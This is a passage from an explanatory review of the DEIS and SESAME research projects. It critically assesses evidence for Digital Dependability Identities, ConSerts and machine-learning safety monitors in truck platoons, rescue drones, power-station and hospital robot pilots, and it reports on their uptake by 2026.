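Even for the simple platoon, the two makers would have to agree on what a speed error is, in which direction it counts and how to state its integrity level. They would also need a common procedure for exchanging and evaluating ConSerts. In 2024, Schneider and colleagues still called the lack of shared formats and protocols a significant obstacle. They do not regard such organisational problems as a fundamental barrier, although it is often unclear who should take the lead. Makers only have to standardise what passes between machines, and can freely design the checks inside their own.

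Boolean conditions impose sharp thresholds on gradual changes in risk. A delay of 299 milliseconds meets the platoon's condition and one of 301 does not, although the risk is almost the same. Monitors such as SafeDrones and SINADRA produce a probability, and a ConSert loses much of that information when it converts the probability to a yes or no. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, argue that such conditions may not capture the uncertainty of real traffic. They feed SafeML's results into a Bayesian network for a simulated platoon, together with speed, distance and sensor quality. The network can then distinguish between a slight deviation, which calls for caution, and several serious problems at once, which call for hard braking. Some sharp thresholds remain, because SafeML reports only whether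 an image is inside or outside the training distribution.

Schneider and colleagues named uncertainty as an open issue in 2015, and Reich and colleagues left probabilistic reasoning to future work in 2020. The 2024 paper again suggests investigating ConSerts that can calculate with probabilities. It argues that the existing version's simple logic is easy to build to a high integrity level and fits established safety engineering. That is a good reason to keep the final decision simple, but it does not help engineers choose how high a probability must be to count as a yes.

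Reich and colleagues require a monitor to meet the integrity level assigned to the hazard it controls, which is ASIL D for the platoon. A false "healthy" from the leader's speed check would let the follower drive too close. The EDDI monitors are far from meeting this requirement. Aslansefat and colleagues assumed perfect monitoring and left false alarms and missed faults to later work. The 2024 paper calls it an open question whether safety measures for monitors that use AI can be as effective as those for conventional software.

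It proposes arranging protection in layers. Sophisticated monitors try to keep the system out of trouble, while safety depends on a simple conventional mechanism behind them. This works well when a monitor can only make a machine more cautious, although an unnecessary emergency landing can also hurt someone. It helps less when a monitor allows the machine to drive closer or fly on, because a wrong answer then reduces the safety margin. The simple mechanism would have to be able to catch that mistake, and engineers would still need high-integrity monitors for many of the gains expected from ConSerts.

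A ConSert also cannot respond to a danger that nobody foresaw. Suppose the platoon reaches a patch of oil where the follower can brake at only 2 m/s², instead of the 5 m/s² assumed in the illustration. The messages arrive on time, both speed readings are correct and every condition in the table is true, so the trucks keep the short gap. Reich and colleagues require engineers to show that their worst-case assumptions are valid for the places where the trucks will operate. Schneider and colleagues add that a system can monitor whether it is still within those limits, but engineers must first have included road grip among them. SafeML might detect that the road looks unlike anything in the training data, but it would not determine that the trucks need more room to stop.

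## What did the tests of DDIs and EDDIs show?

The DEIS partners reported that DDIs improved all four of their industrial systems, and SESAME's researchers reported that EDDIs kept a drone with a failing battery in the air long enough to finish its search. In both projects, the people who ran the tests had also helped develop the technology. The DEIS figures are mostly expert judgements, and the drone results come from a few staged events.

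### How DEIS scored its own systems

In *Quality Improvement Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems*, Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues had each of the four industrial partners score its own system, first without a DDI and then with one. General Motors scored its driver health monitor, Portable Medical Technology scored its cancer app, and AVL scored a platoon of automated trucks. Siemens limited its railway case to one function, the emergency brake command.

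The scores run from 0 to 1 and follow three ISO standards. One covers quality in use (quality from the user's point of view), another covers the system and software, and the third covers the data. Together the standards contain 185 measures, grouped under 28 characteristics such as reliability and efficiency. In five online meetings, a group drawn from the DEIS partners chose 58 measures under 21 characteristics. They looked for measures that were relevant to DDIs and not too laborious to collect.

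For example, they kept a measure of how many of the data items that need an accuracy check receive one. This is close to what a DDI is for, since engineers use a DDI to show that every requirement has evidence. They dropped measures of how attractive the user interface is, because a DDI can't affect that. Selecting measures this way was sensible for finding out where DDIs help, but the average gain across the chosen measures is not an estimate of how much the whole system improved.

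Each company chose its own team. Siemens used two specialists in model-based safety and reliability, a safety engineer and a reliability engineer. The teams applied the formulas in the standards and agreed on the values through expert judgement and consensus. Regan and colleagues report these average gains:

| Group of measures | Before release, four systems | During operation, two systems |
|---|---|---|
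| Quality in use | 25.2 | 15.9 |
| System and software | 10.9 | 17.4 |
| Data | 17.5 | 26.8 |

The gains are in percentage points, although the paper labels them "per cent". General Motors, for instance, raised its effectiveness score from 0.39 to 0.56, a gain of 17 points, or 44% of the original score. The second column includes only General Motors and AVL because the other two companies' systems did not use runtime DDIs.

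None of the 21 characteristics scored in the main evaluation directly measures harm to people, even though the technology is meant for showing that systems are safe. Under "freedom from risk", the partners scored only economic risk. Reliability is related to safety but does not measure it.

### Problems with the scores

The largest gain before release is in efficiency, at 39 points. It depends heavily on Siemens, whose score rises from 0.05 to 0.95. The other three companies gained 18, 19 and 29 points, an average of 22. Siemens's score is a forecast rather than a result, as the company explained that it was "expecting a significant increase" in the objectives achieved in a given time and a significant fall in cost. Leaving Siemens out of the efficiency average would lower the average gain in quality in use from 25.2 to 20.9 points.

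This matters more than the change in the average suggests, because saving work was the main reason for using DDIs before release. Siemens had little room to improve elsewhere. It gave its data full marks for completeness, credibility, precision and compliance both with and without a DDI, because railway equipment must meet those requirements to be certified. The benefit for such a company would have to be getting the same approval with less effort, and Siemens had not yet measured whether DDIs achieved that.

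One of Siemens' printed scores also appears to be wrong. The paper shows its reliability score falling from 0.75 to 0.63, but reports an average reliability gain of 7.0 points across the four systems, which is possible only if Siemens gained 6. If the printed fall is correct, the average gain is 2.5 points. The overall system and software average would drop only slightly, from 10.9 to about 10.3, but readers cannot tell whether a DDI made Siemens' reliability score better or worse.

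The averages also combine very different results. Working out the average gain before release for each company from the published scores gives:

| Company | Quality in use | System and software | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 11.8 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| AVL | 19.3 | 11.9 | 23.6 |
| Portable Medical Technology | 30.5 | 22.3 | 33.8 |
| Siemens | 39.3 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Siemens' 5.0 assumes that its reliability rose by 6 points. With the printed fall, it would be 2.4.

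Portable Medical Technology improved its data scores about eight times as much as Siemens did. It started from low scores, such as 0.19 for the traceability of its data and 0.25 for completeness. DDIs may help most where a company's records are weak. But a small software company with incomplete records might have gained as much from any systematic method, and the evaluation did not compare DDIs with another one. Portable Medical Technology also accounts for the whole average gain in portability, the ease of moving a system to different equipment or surroundings, because the other three companies reported none.

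Siemens considered data confidentiality not applicable to its system, but the table gives it a score of 0 both with and without a DDI. The average therefore counts Siemens as a case in which DDIs brought no improvement. Leaving Siemens out would raise the average gain for confidentiality from about 10 points to nearly 14, so not all the problems in the scoring favour DDIs.

AVL's scores without a DDI differ between the two rounds. Efficiency is 0.25 before release and 0.75 during operation, and portability is 0 before release and 0.90 during operation. Regan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but AVL's team may have scored the engineering work in one round and the moving trucks in the other. The averages do not show that DDIs improve data more in operation than before release, because the two columns cover different sets of companies and, for AVL, different starting points.

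General Motors' starting scores hardly change between the two rounds, and 12 of its 21 gains are identical, so the second round adds little new evidence on those characteristics. Most of the large gains in operation come from AVL, which raised its reliability from 0.43 to 0.99 and the consistency of its data from 0.30 to 1.00. AVL attributed the reliability gain to fewer failures in a given period and better avoidance of failures, and added that notifications took slightly longer to send on average. The paper does not give the number of failures or how long the trucks ran.

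Even real improvements may not be due to the DDI. AVL and Siemens both raised their security scores from 0 to 0.2 before release, and both credited new authentication rules, which check who is sending a message. Engineers can add such rules without a DDI. Making the DDI may have prompted them to add the rules, but another careful review of the system with a different tool might have done the same.

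A control group would have helped to separate these effects. For example, two similar teams could have handled the same design change, one with DDIs and one with its usual tools, while an outside assessor recorded the hours they spent and the errors they missed. DEIS had neither a control group nor an independent assessor. Its evaluation does show that engineers at four companies applied DDIs to their own systems and thought them useful. They also reported where DDIs made no difference. Siemens, for instance, saw no improvement in processor or network use.

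### Three drones searching for people

SESAME also tried the technology on physical robots. The project had 17 partners, according to *SESAME project*, a page by KIOS, the Cypriot research centre that took part in the drone work. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, coordinated the project, and the University of York directed the technical work. The university's April 2021 list of partners includes the robot maker KUKA, Cyprus Civil Defence and Domaine Kox, a Luxembourg winery. The partners planned five use cases, which CORDIS's *Multi-robot systems of the future* places in healthcare, manufacturing, farming and food, and inspection and maintenance.

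The project's final summary, CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, says industrial evaluations showed "significant improvements" for robotics engineers but gives no figures. Nikolaou and colleagues give figures for a search and rescue mission. They connected SESAME's monitors to a control platform for three DJI Matrice 300 drones, each with cameras and an on-board computer. The platform divided the search area among the drones, and software searched the video for people.

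The researchers used two simulation programs as well as field flights. They do not say which figures came from simulation and which from the field, so it is unclear how much of what follows happened in real flights.

One drone's battery overheated, and its charge dropped from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without SESAME's software, the drone stopped searching at once and returned to base for a new battery. With it, SafeDrones kept recalculating the probability that the drone would fail, and the drone continued until that estimate reached 0.9 at about 510 seconds. By then the search was complete, and the drone began an emergency landing. The researchers report availability of about 91% with the software and 80% without it.

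These figures depend partly on an assumed mission end at about 510 seconds and an estimated 60 seconds to change the battery. The researchers do not give the formula for availability. The battery change alone doesn't explain a 20% loss, because it takes up only about 12% of the mission. It is also unclear why a drone that searched without interruption scores 91% rather than 100%. The difference between the two results is 11 percentage points of availability, although the paper calls it an 11% improvement in mission completion time.

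A bigger problem is that the drone gained that time by flying on until its own software estimated the chance of failure at 90%, while the comparison drone returned home at the first sign of trouble. The comparison drone was probably safer for anyone underneath. SESAME's definition of dependability includes availability, so the extra time is still a gain of a kind, but it does not show that the mission became safer, and the mission may even have become more dangerous.

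In a rescue, it can be right to accept that danger, since a few more minutes of searching might save someone's life. The threshold should depend on how likely the drone is to find a survivor and how likely it is to hit someone if it falls. Nikolaou and colleagues set it at 0.9 in advance and reported no results for other values. At 0.5, for example, the drone would have landed earlier and might not have finished the search, so the gain in availability would have been smaller. Testing several thresholds would have shown how much risk each extra minute of flight added.

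In the test of detecting people, the system combined SafeML and SINADRA with a third monitor, DeepKnowledge, which looks at how the artificial neurons in the image recognition software respond to new images. At a higher altitude, the monitors estimated uncertainty above the researchers' assumed 90% threshold. The drone descended, the uncertainty fell to about 75%, and the researchers report that accuracy rose to 99.8%.

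The reported results do not include the accuracy at the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also do not include the number of images or people the figure covers. A drone flying at the lower altitude from the start might have done just as well, though it would have taken longer to cover the same area. That drone would be the useful comparison, because a good monitor should let a drone fly high where the view is clear and come down only where it has to.

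The software was 99.8% accurate when its uncertainty was 75%, so the uncertainty figure cannot be the chance that a detection is wrong. It can still serve as a rough warning that a drone should take a closer look. But engineers could not use it directly to work out how likely the drone is to miss a person, and they would have to test the system to choose the threshold for a closer look.

In the last test, an attacker sent false messages through ROS, the Robot Operating System that many robots use to pass data between programs. In the comparison case, these messages pulled the drone off its planned route. With SESAME's software, the security EDDI detected the attack immediately, and the ConSerts switched the drone to another way of finding its position. A nearby drone recognised the attacked drone on camera and estimated how far away it was. From this estimate and the nearby drone's own position,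 the software could calculate where the attacked drone was and guide it to a safe landing without satellite navigation.

This is the most convincing of the three results because every step worked: one component detected the problem, another selected a response, and the drones carried it out together. But the test covered only one type of attack, which the engineers knew about beforehand. The paper does not report how often the software misses an attack or raises a false alarm, which could take a working drone out of the search.

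### The power station and hospital pilots

Papoutsakis and colleagues applied the security method in two pilots. One used drones to inspect a power station in Cyprus, both routinely and in emergencies, such as after an earthquake. The other used TIAGo robots from the Spanish company PAL Robotics to carry out hospital tasks alongside people. PAL Robotics tested its robots in simulation and then in its own kitchen area, not in a hospital.

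For security reasons, the researchers could not publish the weaknesses they found in the pilot systems. They illustrated the method with ROS instead, because both pilots used it, and found 11 publicly known vulnerabilities. In one, a critical function did not check who was using it. In another, a program copied data without first checking its size, which can let an attacker overwrite the computer's memory.

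This result supports the part of the method that engineers use before release. Automating the search is useful because finding the 11 vulnerabilities by hand would be tedious and the list would soon be out of date. The test doesn't measure how well a security EDDI detects attacks on a working robot or handles unpublished vulnerabilities.

### Uptake by 2026

A limited search of public sources in December 2026 found no commercial product that uses DDIs or EDDIs, and no certifier or safety standard that has accepted one. The search may have missed internal use, since companies don't always publish which tools they use. But the two projects would have had good reason to announce an approval in their final summaries, and neither did.

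The final DEIS summary on CORDIS reports 35 peer-reviewed papers and 20 "tangible outcomes", each with a one-page success story, but describes making use of the results as "very challenging". One reason it gives is that DDIs are an addition to other engineering methods and tools. A company would have to keep its existing tools as well, which makes DDIs harder to sell than a replacement would be. The project released the core technology openly, while the industrial partners kept more control over what they had developed for their own use cases.

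The public code includes the ODE format, example models, and scripts for creating, combining and checking DDIs. A copy of DEIS's *DDI Scripting Tools* on GitHub has 104 recorded changes but no packaged release, so users have to build the tools from source code. It is unclear when the original ODE code was last changed. SESAME's GitHub page lists eight public repositories, including one for DeepKnowledge and one for a language for describing building floor plans.

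Research on the format continued. SESAME extended the ODE for the safety and security of robot teams and added EDDI functions to HiP-HOPS and safeTbox, according to the CORDIS list of its results. In 2023, Marc Zeller of Siemens and colleagues from Fraunhofer IESE, all of whom had worked on DDIs before, published a paper presenting the ODE as a format for exchanging safety information.

Researchers at universities outside DEIS have since taken up the ODE format too. In *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel to Support Safety and Security*, Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues compared it with ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, and found several gaps. The ODE has an element for an attacker's goal but none for a threat, which the standard requires engineers to analyse. Engineers can record that an attack causes a failure, but they cannot place the individual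 steps of the attack in a fault tree. This limits their ability to analyse attacks and faults together, which DEIS saw as one of the format's advantages.

They solve this by treating an attack as a kind of failure, so it can appear anywhere in the tree, and by letting engineers break it into smaller steps. They try this on an automated car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and is hit from behind. A blurred camera image could cause this, but so could malicious software, which an attacker might install over the network or from a USB stick after breaking into the car. The extended format can hold all of these causes in one tree.

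The car is an invented example, so it shows that the extended format can express such a case, but not that the format would save a manufacturer time. The work by Grechi and colleagues is still evidence of interest in the ODE, because they chose to repair it when they could have designed their own format. It also shows that a company would have had to extend the ODE before using it for car cybersecurity.
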